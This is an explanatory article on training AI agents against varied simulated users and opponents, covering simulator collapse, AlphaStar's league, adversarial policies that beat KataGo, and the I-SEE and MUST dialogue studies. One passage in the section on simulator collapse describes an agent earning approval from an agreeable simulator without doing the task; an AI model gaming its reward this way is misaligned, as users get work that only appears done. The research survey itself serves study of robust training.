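# Training AI agents against diverse simulated users and partners: methods and evidence

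## Why an agent trained against one simulator can fail with people

Training against diverse simulated users and partners is a group of machine learning methods for producing AI agents that work well with people they have never met. The agent may be a customer-service chatbot, a writing assistant or a player in a team game. Developers can seldom find enough human volunteers to train such an agent, so they train it with a program that simulates a person. An agent trained with only one such program tends to learn that program's habits, which can be useless with people. These methods try to prevent this by varying the simulated users and partners the agent trains with.

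### Learning from a simulated partner

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard terms. The agent acts on an environment and receives an observation in return. A number called the reward measures how well the agent is doing. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its next action, and an episode is one complete run. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average total reward per episode.

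In a conversation, an episode is one dialogue and an action is one message from the agent. Most of the randomness comes from the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. The agent observes the dialogue up to the user's latest message and replies, and the user's reaction determines the next observation. The user is therefore the environment's transition function, which determines what happens next. A user simulator is a program, today usually a language model, that takes the user's place, so changing the simulator changes the environment the agent learns in.

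Suh and colleagues use a typical training procedure. The simulator receives a goal, such as having a text rewritten concisely, and writes the opening message. The assistant replies without seeing the goal, and the two continue for at most five exchanges. Two other language models, which do see the goal, then score the conversation from 0 to 10, and their average score is the reward. The learning algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), runs a group of attempts from the same starting point, often about eight, and compares each reward with the group's average. It then changes the assistant's network to make the messages from above-average attempts more likely.

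In games, too, the learner can treat a training partner as part of the environment. A training partner is any agent, friendly or hostile, that the learner interacts with during training. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains this approach for games in which players take turns and see the whole state of play. In self-play, the partners are copies of the learner, and they can settle on a convention that no outsider shares. For example, two copies that both step to their left in a narrow corridor will always pass each other, but each will bump into a person who steps to their own right.

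A best response to a partner, or to a mixture of partners, is the policy that scores highest on average against it. Reinforcement learning searches for a best response to whatever the agent trains with, and that policy can do very well against one partner and poorly against the next. The slides for *SimpleStrat*, a method for making language models' output more varied, include a small example in which a model invited to play rock-paper-scissors chose rock 99 times in 100. The best response is to play paper every time, which wins 99% of the rounds. Against an opponent who mixes the three moves evenly, the same policy wins a third of its rounds, and a person who notices the pattern will beat it every time.

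### Mode collapse and simulator collapse

The model's bias toward rock is an example of mode collapse, in which a model gives a few typical outputs far more often than the range of real ones warrants. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives another example: a model asked repeatedly to name a US state keeps naming California and Texas. The paper attributes much of the effect to the ratings that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant, because people like familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful.

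Zhang and colleagues model the rating as the reply's true worth plus α times the logarithm of *p*, where *p* is the probability that the raw model gives that reply and α measures how strongly raters prefer typical replies. They estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the raw model used. Training to maximise this rating, with a penalty of strength β for straying from the raw model, makes the probability of equally good replies proportional to *p* raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. Because γ is greater than 1, training shifts probability from rare replies to common ones. If the raw model splits its answers 70 to 30 between two equally good replies, a γ of 3.5 makes the split 95 to 5.

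A simulator's most common behaviour may also differ from that of real users. Most simulators are role-playing simulators, which are general language models instructed to act as a user. These models were trained to be helpful and explicit, whereas real users can be vague, impatient or uncooperative. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that use software tools. The same agent, built on GPT-5.5, succeeded with 63.6% of real users and with 82.4% to 84.4% of the users played by three leading commercial models. When two small pretrained models played the user, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. These results come from testing a finished agent, so they show only that simulators make people seem easier or harder to serve than they are.

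Training adds a further problem, because the policy shifts toward whatever the simulator rewards. For example, *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that if a simulator agrees with the agent's mistakes, the agent can earn approval without doing the task. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) use the term "simulator collapse" for the failure in which a policy overfits to the dominant behaviour of a mode-collapsed simulator and transfers poorly to other simulators and people.

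### An example with numbers

Suppose a booking agent meets two kinds of user. Quick users answer whatever the agent asks. Wary users want to know why it needs each detail and leave if it rushes them. Strategy X asks for everything at once and succeeds with 90% of quick users and 20% of wary ones. Strategy Y goes step by step and succeeds with 70% of both.

If the simulator plays a quick user 95% of the time and a wary user otherwise, X succeeds in 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5% of training conversations and Y in 70%, so training favors X. If real users are half quick and half wary, X succeeds with 55% of them and Y with 70%. X's training score, though accurate for the simulated users, is 31.5 points too high for the real ones. X beats Y only when more than 5/7 of users, or about 71%, are quick.

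A flexible policy could do better than either X or Y by first asking a question to find out whether the user is quick or wary, then treating quick users as X does and wary ones as Y does. Suppose the extra question lowers its success rate by three points with every user.

| Policy | Quick users | Wary users | 95% quick | 50% quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 86.5% | 55% |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
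| Asks first | 87% | 67% | 86% | 77% |

Asking first is clearly the best policy for the mixed population, but it scores half a point lower than X against the collapsed simulator. The agent also gets little chance to discover the value of asking first, because a simulator that plays a quick user 95% of the time produces no wary users in about two-thirds of groups of eight training conversations.

Researchers met the same failure long before they used language models to simulate users. In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues fitted three statistical user models to 697 recorded telephone-style booking dialogues between people and four existing systems (*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*). The simplest model predicted the user's next move from the system's last move alone, while the most complex also tracked the user's goal, memory and satisfaction.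 With each model, they trained a policy to collect and confirm four facts about a flight. They then scored the policy, giving it 25 points for each fact collected and 25 for each fact confirmed, and subtracting one point for each system action.

The policy trained with the crudest user model scored 129.9 with that model, ahead of the best handcrafted system at 108.2, but 62.9 with the most elaborate model. In many situations, the policy repeated a fact in passing and waited for the user to confirm it, which worked because the crude model nearly always produced some reply. The better models often stayed silent, as people do when nobody has asked them anything, so the policy wasted many turns. Policies trained with the two better models did about as well with the crude model as the policy trained with it. This is an early hint that the quality of a simulator matters as well as the number of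 simulators.

### What variety cannot repair

Adding simulators doesn't help if they share the same habit. Three simulators that are each quick 95% of the time make a mixture that is quick 95% of the time, and X wins again with 86.5%. Researchers disagree about how similar language models from different companies are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that nobody collected human answers for comparison, and that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. But in their own data, 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI used a river in 80.5% of 750 answers when asked for a metaphor about time. Time was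 among the least varied of their twelve topics, and metaphors are not customer messages, so the figure shows only that models from different companies can share a habit. Developers who combine simulators have to check for shared habits.

Training with varied simulators also leaves out any kind of user that none of them simulates. Imagine a version of Y that ends the conversation whenever a user writes in Spanish. If every simulated user writes in English, this version earns the same reward as Y, so training cannot favor Y. The 2005 experiment has a real gap of this kind. None of its three user models captured people's difficulty answering many questions at once, and all three policies opened by asking for all four facts together. On average, the policies requested over 90% of the missing facts in each situation, compared with 24% to 43% for the handcrafted systems. Testing each policy on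 the other two user models could not expose this fault, because those models had the same gap.

The third difficulty is that a wider mixture of simulated users can misrepresent how common each type is among real people. If people are quick 95% of the time, an agent that trains on an even split and chooses between X and Y will choose Y and succeed with 70% of people, 16.5 points below the 86.5% it would have reached with X. If the agent can also ask first, the loss shrinks to half a point, so how much an agent loses by preparing for rare users depends on whether its policy can learn to tell users apart.

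A simulator can lead to the right choice between X and Y without copying the population exactly, as long as the simulated and real shares of quick users are both above or both below 71%. For example, a simulator that acts as a quick user 60% of the time leads to the right choice for a population in which half the users are quick. Crude variety therefore sometimes helps, but it is not guaranteed to, because the simulated share can still be on the wrong side of 71%.

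### Where to add variety

The smallest change is to vary the replies of a single simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulator at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. At 0.1, the simulator was close to deterministic, and the agent earned more reward in training while becoming less competent at the tasks. At 1.0, the agent's competence did not decline. Greater randomness makes rare replies more frequent, but it cannot add behaviour to which the model gives almost no probability.

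A developer can control the mix of simulated users by adding personas, or short character descriptions, to the simulator's instructions. For example, every second episode could have a wary user. The simulator's model must then play the part convincingly. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated worlds for language agents, describes a related technique that rewrites precise requests as vague ones, so that the agent learns when to ask for clarification.

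A simulator ensemble is a set of user simulators that together train one agent. The counterpart in games is a partner population, a set of different partners from which the trainer draws one for each episode. In co-training, developers keep updating the simulators while the agent learns, so a trick that works early in training may stop working later. The environment can also change, as in Murphy's example of a video game that generates a new level for every episode. The agent then has to cope with a whole family of levels and gains little by memorising one.

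A different remedy is to make the simulator more faithful to real users. A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained further on real users' messages so that it writes as they do. It may behave in more varied ways than a role-playing simulator, but the aim is to match people, including how often they behave in each way.

### Three grades of test

The weakest useful test pairs the finished agent with a held-out simulator, one not used in training. This catches tricks that depend on one simulator's quirks but misses quirks that the simulators share. For example, if the held-out simulator is also quick 95% of the time, X gets 86.5% again. A more demanding test uses a human proxy, a model fitted to human data that stands in for people. In games, researchers usually build one by behaviour cloning, which means training a model to imitate recorded human actions. A proxy reflects only the people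 and situations in its recordings. In cooperative games, such tests aim to measure zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate well with a partner never met in training, without further learning. Tests with real people give the most direct evidence, but they are slow and expensive.

Suh and colleagues applied all three grades to one assistant that had trained against a role-playing simulator. Training raised its score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The trained assistant scored 16.7 points more than the untrained one with a differently instructed role-playing simulator, and 11.9 points more with a proxy fitted to real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, who compared assistants side by side on writing tasks, they preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. An assistant that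 had trained against a fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the same untrained assistant. Judge scores and human preferences are different measures and can't be compared exactly, but here even a proxy built from human messages showed a gain that did not appear in people's preferences.

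## Populations of opponents in competitive games: Capture the Flag and AlphaStar

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents with large and varied sets of partners in two competitive video games, Capture the Flag and StarCraft II. In both games the agents beat most of the people they played. Researchers use populations either to supply an agent with partners or to help tune the training process, and only the first use makes the agent's experience more varied.

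### Tuning with a population

Training a neural network depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network. The best values often change during training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way of adjusting these settings as training proceeds. Many networks learn in parallel, each with its own settings. In one version, the algorithm regularly ranks the networks by their recent rewards and replaces each one in the bottom 20% with a copy of one from the top 20%, including its settings. It then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random.

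A toy example in the paper shows why copying helps. Two learners try to maximise 1.2 − (*x*² + *y*²), starting from *x* = *y* = 0.9, but one can improve only *x* and the other only *y*. Alone, each brings its own coordinate to zero and gets stuck at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one's position every four steps and then slightly changes its own direction, they reach the maximum of 1.2.

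On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game tasks, the method raised the best agent's average score to 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for an equal number of learners whose settings were random and fixed. The agents never met in a game, so the gain didn't come from varied partners. Copying also reduces variety. In the two experiments where Jaderberg and colleagues traced the networks' ancestry, every final network descended from the same initial one.

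### Capture the Flag

The Capture the Flag project used one population for both purposes. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together on a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents received only the screen image and the game's points, and the map varied from game to game.

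To set up a training game, the system picked one agent at random and drew three others from the population, favouring agents of similar skill. It estimated skill with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and turn past results into predicted chances of winning. A candidate's weight in the draw was proportional to exp(−(*P* − 0.5)²/2σ²), where *P* was the first agent's predicted chance of beating it and σ = 1/6. An evenly matched candidate was about seven times as likely to be drawn as one the first agent was predicted to beat five times in six. The system then split the four agents into teams at random, so two agents could be teammates in one game and opponents in the next.

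An agent can learn little from a win or loss after five minutes about which of its thousands of actions mattered, so each agent had its own internal reward, a set of weights on 13 game events such as picking up a flag. Learning ran in two loops. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning adjusted the agent's network to maximise this internal reward. The outer loop used population-based training, which measured success by the chance of winning. Weaker agents copied the networks, reward weights and settings of stronger ones, and the algorithm then altered some of the copied values.

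The researchers tested the trained agents with 40 people who had experience of first-person games. Each person played seven games in randomly mixed teams of people and agents, without being told which players were agents and without being allowed to communicate. Teams of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when teamed with an agent, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning against two agents. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. The evidence is weak, because mixed teams seldom won and a skilled agent can capture flags without adapting to its teammate.

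The agents also had faster and steadier aim. Their tagging attempts succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people, so aim explains only part of their advantage.

Two professional game testers then looked for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on a single complex map that the agents had not trained on, the testers were winning consistently. They had worked out the agents' preferred routes, drawn maps and coordinated their runs to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. The agents evidently still had predictable habits after training with 30 partners, but the testers found those habits hard to exploit when the map kept changing.

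It is difficult to tell how much the variety of partners contributed. In a test where two copies of an agent fetched flags together without opponents, agents trained by self-play scored 9 flags per match, and otherwise identical agents trained in a population scored 14. But the population-trained agents had benefited from copying and tuning as well as from varied partners. Letting the agents learn their internal rewards raised the score to 23, and a network with fast and slow components raised it to 37, both larger gains than the one from population training. The researchers list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse among the method's limitations.

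### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's designers made diversity an explicit goal. In StarCraft II, two players build bases and armies in real time. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and strategies. No strategy beats all the others, so an agent trained by self-play can cycle, learning to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat earlier ones. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) describes a training system meant to prevent this.

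In the first stage, a network learned to imitate human players by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The researchers also extracted a summary of the player's strategy from each recording, including the first 20 buildings and units, and trained the network to follow the strategy in a given summary.

Reinforcement learning then started from this imitation network, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A penalty discouraged the agent from making choices very different from the imitation network's. In some games, the main agents also earned extra reward for following a strategy summary drawn at random from the human recordings.

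The opponents came from a league, a growing collection of frozen copies of the agents in training. Three kinds of agent added copies to it:

- **Main agents** were the ones meant for use against people. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% against past members of the league. The remaining 15% went to earlier main agents that they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
- **Main exploiters** trained to beat the current main agents and so expose their weaknesses. Once one could beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, the system saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network.
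- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat. They too joined on reaching a 70% win rate or running out of time, and then had a 25% chance of being reset.

The full league trained three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters for 44 days, and produced almost 900 frozen players.

With so many opponents, picking one uniformly at random would waste many games on players that the agent already beats. It would also give a rare but damaging strategy only about one game in 900. The league instead used prioritised fictitious self-play. An agent *A* meets a frozen opponent *B* with probability

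*f*(*P*[*A* beats *B*]) / Σ *f*(*P*[*A* beats *C*]),

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents *C*. The standard weighting is *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the agent's chance of winning and a larger *p* concentrates games on the hardest opponents. A second weighting, *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), favours opponents at the agent's own level, which suits an agent that is losing too often to learn. For a league with three opponents and *p* = 2, the shares of games would be:

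| Chance of beating the opponent | Uniform choice | Hardest first | Own level first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Training against a uniform mixture of opponents improves an agent's average result. Giving more weight to the opponents it finds hardest brings training closer to improving its worst result, which leaves fewer weaknesses for a specialised opponent to exploit.

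### What made AlphaStar strong

Vinyals and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, in shorter training runs on one map with one race. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On the paper's scale, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about three in four games against the agents trained without exploiters. A second measure, which compared whole leagues using each league's least exploitable mixture of players, rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

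This comparison is better evidence that diversity helps than the Capture the Flag one, because only the makeup of the league changed. But the test opponents included 40 early players from a full league, 20 of them league exploiters. The rating therefore partly measures how well an agent handles a kind of opponent that only agents from the full league had trained against.

Pure self-play did almost as well on average as the mixture of self-play and prioritised opponents, with a rating of 1,519 against 1,540. But its lowest win rate against any past version was 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture.

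Human data mattered more than the makeup of the league. Without human data, the agent's rating was 149. Imitation alone gave 936, and reinforcement learning from that starting point gave 1,020. Adding the penalty for straying from the imitation network raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the human strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. Human data helped partly because random trial and error almost never produces the thousands of coordinated actions that a new strategy needs. The recordings also kept the agent practising many human styles of play. Because much of AlphaStar's diversity came from human data, its success cannot be credited to diversity separately from that data.

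In its final test, AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts and with limits on how fast it could act. It was rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which placed it in the top league, Grandmaster, with all three races and above 99.8% of ranked players. The imitation network alone had ranked above 84%. Because the accounts were anonymous, opponents could not study AlphaStar's habits, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit it in repeated play.

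A strong record against human opponents also does not show how well an agent would work with human partners, which has to be tested in cooperative games. StarCraft is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, an ideal policy guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. For example, a player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability will break even on average against anyone, without knowing how people usually play. Partners have no such guarantee when they need a shared convention, such as which side to pass on when they meet in a corridor.

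### Go programs that lost to weak opponents

Even in zero-sum games, training can stop far short of the ideal policy. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a policy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how close a real system comes by targeting KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play and played far better than any human.

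The researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but could not read the network's weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although its training had used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. Amateurs could easily beat the adversary because it had learned little about Go beyond this tactic.

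People can use the trap too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) found related weaknesses in a leading simulated-football agent whose 45 days of training included self-play. They searched for situations in which it played badly, and found many where weaker policies did better and some where it scored own goals.

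KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contained the trap. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against an updated version, but after further training it won 47% of games against the same version, even with KataGo searching more deeply. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried a stronger defence, alternating over nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defence, still won 81% of games at a moderate search depth, but only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much.

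The many opponents from the nine rounds varied little, since each adversary developed from the one before and all used some form of the ring trap. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary. They suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, since an agent that plays only opponents of equal strength has little reason to explore unusual positions.

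Training against a population of opponents is one proposed way to make agents harder to exploit. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, compared it with self-play in two small zero-sum games. They trained an agent, froze it, and measured how long a new adversary needed to learn to beat it. In Laser Tag, where two players try to hit each other with a beam, adversaries overtook self-play agents after an average of less than 15 million training steps. Agents trained against 20 to 80 opponents generally took longer to beat, and larger populations tended to help more, though the results were noisy. Each opponent needed as much training as the agent itself, so a population of 80 took 81 times as much computation as self-play. In the other game, Simple Push, using more than two opponents did not help significantly more. The opponents differed only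 in the random starting values of their networks, so adding more may have added little variety.

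## Several user simulators for booking and enquiry dialogues: I-SEE and MUST

Long before large language models could simulate users, dialogue researchers trained agents for narrow tasks such as finding a restaurant or booking a train. Two projects trained such agents with several user simulators. I-SEE (2021) used copies of one simulator that differed only in the random starting values of their networks, like the opponents in Czempin and Gleave's games. MUST (2023) combined simulators of different designs, and its developers also tested the agents with people.

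### Goals, agendas and rewards

In a task-oriented dialogue, the user has a goal that the agent cannot see. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, divide this goal into constraints, such as a central bar that serves beer, and requests, such as its name, address and phone number. Their simulator turns the goal into a stack of things to say, with "goodbye" at the bottom. At each turn it takes one or more items off the top, and it can add new ones in response to the agent's replies. If the agent offers a wine bar and asks about price, the simulator adds "cheap" and then "no, beer" above it, so it corrects the mistake first and answers the price question a turn later.

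The policy in such a system chooses among a few dialogue acts, such as asking for reservation details or presenting a search result. Other components interpret the user's sentences and put the agent's act into words. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) gave the agent 1 point for a successful dialogue, −1 for a failure, and −0.1 for each additional turn. Maximising this reward mostly means maximising the success rate, the share of dialogues in which the user's goal is met.

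An agenda-based simulator needs expert rules but no recorded dialogues. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues trained a policy on one with hand-set probabilities, and the policy succeeded in 145 of 160 dialogues with 40 people. A learned simulator is instead a network trained on recordings to predict what the user will do next. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds. Policies trained on its learned simulator averaged 96.6% success when tested on that simulator and 94.0% on an agenda-based one. Policies trained on the agenda-based simulator averaged 99.5% when tested on it but 45.5% on the learned one.

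The difference between the agenda-trained policies and those trained with the learned simulator almost disappeared in dialogues with people. Among the agenda-trained policies, the one that did best with the learned simulator succeeded in 71.5% of dialogues with that simulator and 90.0% of 250 dialogues with people. Among the policies trained with the learned simulator, the one that did best with it succeeded in 98.0% of dialogues with the simulator and 91.8% with people, and another reached 93.4% with people. The test with people was easier in one way, because a suitable restaurant always existed. Even so, a policy that does badly with an unfamiliar simulator may still do well with people.

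### I-SEE: short detours with imperfect copies

*High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Tang, Kulkarni and Yang, 2021) starts from a rule-based simulator, of the agenda-based kind, for MultiWOZ, a collection of 8,438 labelled dialogues about restaurants, hotels, trains and four other subjects. An agent that trains only with such a simulator may fail when a user asks something unusual. In one of the paper's examples, the agent answers a question about a hotel's location with a remark about tourist attractions.

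To add variety, they trained several neural networks to imitate the simulator. Each network receives the user's goal and the agent's acts so far, and predicts the simulator's next acts. Because the networks start from different random values, they make different mistakes.

These mistakes add up over a dialogue. If a copy makes a sensible choice 95% of the time, the chance that all its choices are sensible is 77% over 5 turns and 60% over 10. A mistake can also lead to a situation absent from the copy's training data, where it is more likely to go wrong again. An agent that learns from whole dialogues with the copies therefore adapts partly to their mistakes.

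I-SEE (Intermittent Short Extension Ensemble) limits this exposure. The agent first holds complete dialogues with the original simulator. The algorithm then picks a random moment from these dialogues and has a randomly chosen copy play the user from there for at most five turns. It repeats this until there is one turn with a copy for every five with the original. The agent learns from all the turns, the copies train further on the new dialogues with the original, and the cycle begins again.

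Tang and colleagues tried this with three reinforcement learning algorithms and measured the success rate of each agent:

| Algorithm | Original simulator only | Whole dialogues with copies | I-SEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 77.9% | 69.0% | 84.5% |
| DQN | 74.4% | 72.1% | 85.2% |
| GDPL | 86.5% | 72.8% | 93.2% |

Increasing the number of copies, the length of the detours or the share of turns with copies first raised success and then lowered it. The best setting used five copies. A rival method that co-trained the simulator with the agent reached 70.1%.

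All these scores come from tests with the original simulator, which the I-SEE agents had trained with most of the time. They show that a little random variation can help an agent learn to serve one simulator, but not that the agent copes better with other simulators or with people. These tests also penalise an agent for adapting to behaviour that the original simulator lacks, even if real users behave that way. The copies learned only from the original simulator, so they contain no new information about people.

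### MUST: simulators of different designs

*One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varies how the simulators are built. Its framework, MUST (Multiple User SimulaTors), uses six simulators that Shi and colleagues had made for restaurant search in MultiWOZ. Three follow a hand-written agenda, and three use a recurrent neural network (RNN) trained on recorded dialogues. For their wording, some fill in templates, some retrieve sentences that people wrote, and some generate their own. Liu and colleagues added another simulator by fine-tuning a small GPT language model on 6,000 simulated dialogues and then on 1,310 human ones.

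Shi and colleagues had already found that an agent trained with one of the six simulators often failed with the others. The agent trained with Agenda-Template succeeded in 97.5% of dialogues with that simulator but in only 54% with Agenda-Retrieval, which follows similar rules but uses people's wording. The agent trained with RNN-Template succeeded in 99% of dialogues with its own simulator and 23% with Agenda-Retrieval. Shi and colleagues attribute the RNN-trained agents' weakness to their rarely being asked, in training, whether anything else was available. The RNN simulators had learned the main paths through the recorded dialogues and seldom asked this, while the agenda simulators had an explicit rule for it. The agent trained with Agenda-Retrieval succeeded in at least 82% of dialogues with every simulator.

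In the main MUST experiment, the agent trained with four simulators: Agenda-Template, Agenda-Retrieval, RNN-Template and GPT. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of combining these four, and used the other three simulators only for testing.

The merging strategy combines dialogues from different simulators with human dialogues, trains one new simulator on them, and then trains the agent with that simulator. The share of dialogues from each source is fixed before the agent starts to learn, so it cannot be adjusted to give the agent more practice with the users it handles badly.

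In the continual-learning strategy, the agent trains with one simulator until it stops improving and then moves to the next. This causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. After training with Agenda-Template and then Agenda-Retrieval, the agent succeeded in 93% of dialogues with Agenda-Retrieval. Training with RNN-Template cut that to 59.5%, and training with GPT cut it to 47.5%. The agent's average over the four simulators fell from 92.4% to 75.3%. With a different order of simulators, the final average was 84.1%, so the result also depends on the order.

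The uniform strategy picks one of the four simulators at random for each dialogue, with equal probability. The agent keeps training with all four, so it has less opportunity to forget how to handle any of them, but it trains as often with simulators it has mastered as with those it finds difficult.

### Choosing the next simulator

The adaptive strategy changes the chance of choosing each simulator as the agent learns. Liu and colleagues treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide plays among slot machines with unknown payoffs. In a standard method, UCB1, each machine's score is its average payoff plus a bonus that is larger for machines played less often, and the gambler plays the machine with the highest score.

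MUST modifies this method. Let *x*ⱼ be the agent's latest success rate with simulator *j*, *n*ⱼ the number of training dialogues it has had with that simulator, and *t* the total number of training dialogues. The chance *p*ⱼ of drawing simulator *j* comes from three steps:

*s*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ + √(2 ln *t* / *n*ⱼ)

*z*ⱼ = 1 / (*s*ⱼ − τ × the lowest success rate)

*p*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ / (the sum of *z* over all simulators)

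The inversion in the middle step gives larger shares to simulators with which the agent does badly. The constant τ, set to 0.75, controls how strongly the shares differ. For the first 40,000 training dialogues, each simulator is equally likely to be chosen. Then, after every 2,000 training dialogues, the algorithm tests the agent in 200 dialogues with each simulator and recalculates the shares.

Suppose an agent has just finished the 40,000 dialogues, 10,000 with each of four simulators. The bonus for each simulator is √(2 × 10.6 / 10,000), or about 0.046. If the lowest success rate is 60%, the amount to subtract is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45.

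| Simulator | Success rate | With bonus | Minus 0.45 | Inverse | Share of next dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.646 | 0.196 | 5.10 | 46% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.846 | 0.396 | 2.53 | 23% |
| C | 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.546 | 1.83 | 16% |
| D | 0.99 | 1.036 | 0.586 | 1.71 | 15% |

Simulator A gets three times as many dialogues as D, much as AlphaStar's league gave more games to the opponents an agent found hardest. But D still gets 15% of the dialogues, so the agent practises with it regularly. If the agent starts to forget how to deal with D, its success rate with D will fall in the next test and D's share will rise.

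Liu and colleagues intended the bonus to give further protection against forgetting. It makes the shares slightly more equal, since A would get 50% without it. However, because the rule adds the bonus before the inversion, a larger bonus lowers the share of a simulator the agent has rarely met, whereas in UCB1 it favours rarely tried options. If the agent had met B in only 2,000 of the 40,000 dialogues, with the rest split equally among the other simulators, B's share would drop from 23% to 20%.

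Liu and colleagues report that the agent learned more slowly without the bonus. But the version they tested also left out the subtraction, and leaving that out would lower A's share in the example to 33%, much closer to equal chances. So the slower learning may have had little to do with the bonus. Two other versions add the bonus after the inversion, so that it does favour neglected simulators, and with them the agent learned about as fast as with the main version.

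Agenda-Retrieval was the hardest simulator and was used for 45.1% of the training dialogues. The adaptive strategy reached a high success rate in fewer training dialogues than the uniform one. These counts exclude the test dialogues, which add 800 for every 2,000 training dialogues when there are four simulators.

### Scores with familiar and unfamiliar simulators

Liu and colleagues ran 200 test dialogues for each pair of agent and simulator. The table shows average success rates and the results of their test with people.

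| Agent trained with | Four simulators used in MUST | Three held-out simulators | All seven | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-Template | 82.0% | 80.7% | 81.4% | 76% |
| Agenda-Retrieval | 91.3% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 84% |
| RNN-Template | 57.0% | 72.3% | 63.6% | 34% |
| GPT | 72.8% | 81.8% | 76.6% | 58% |
| Merged simulator | 89.0% | 91.3% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Four, uniform | 91.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 92% |
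| Four, adaptive | 91.6% | 94.7% | 92.9% | 92% |

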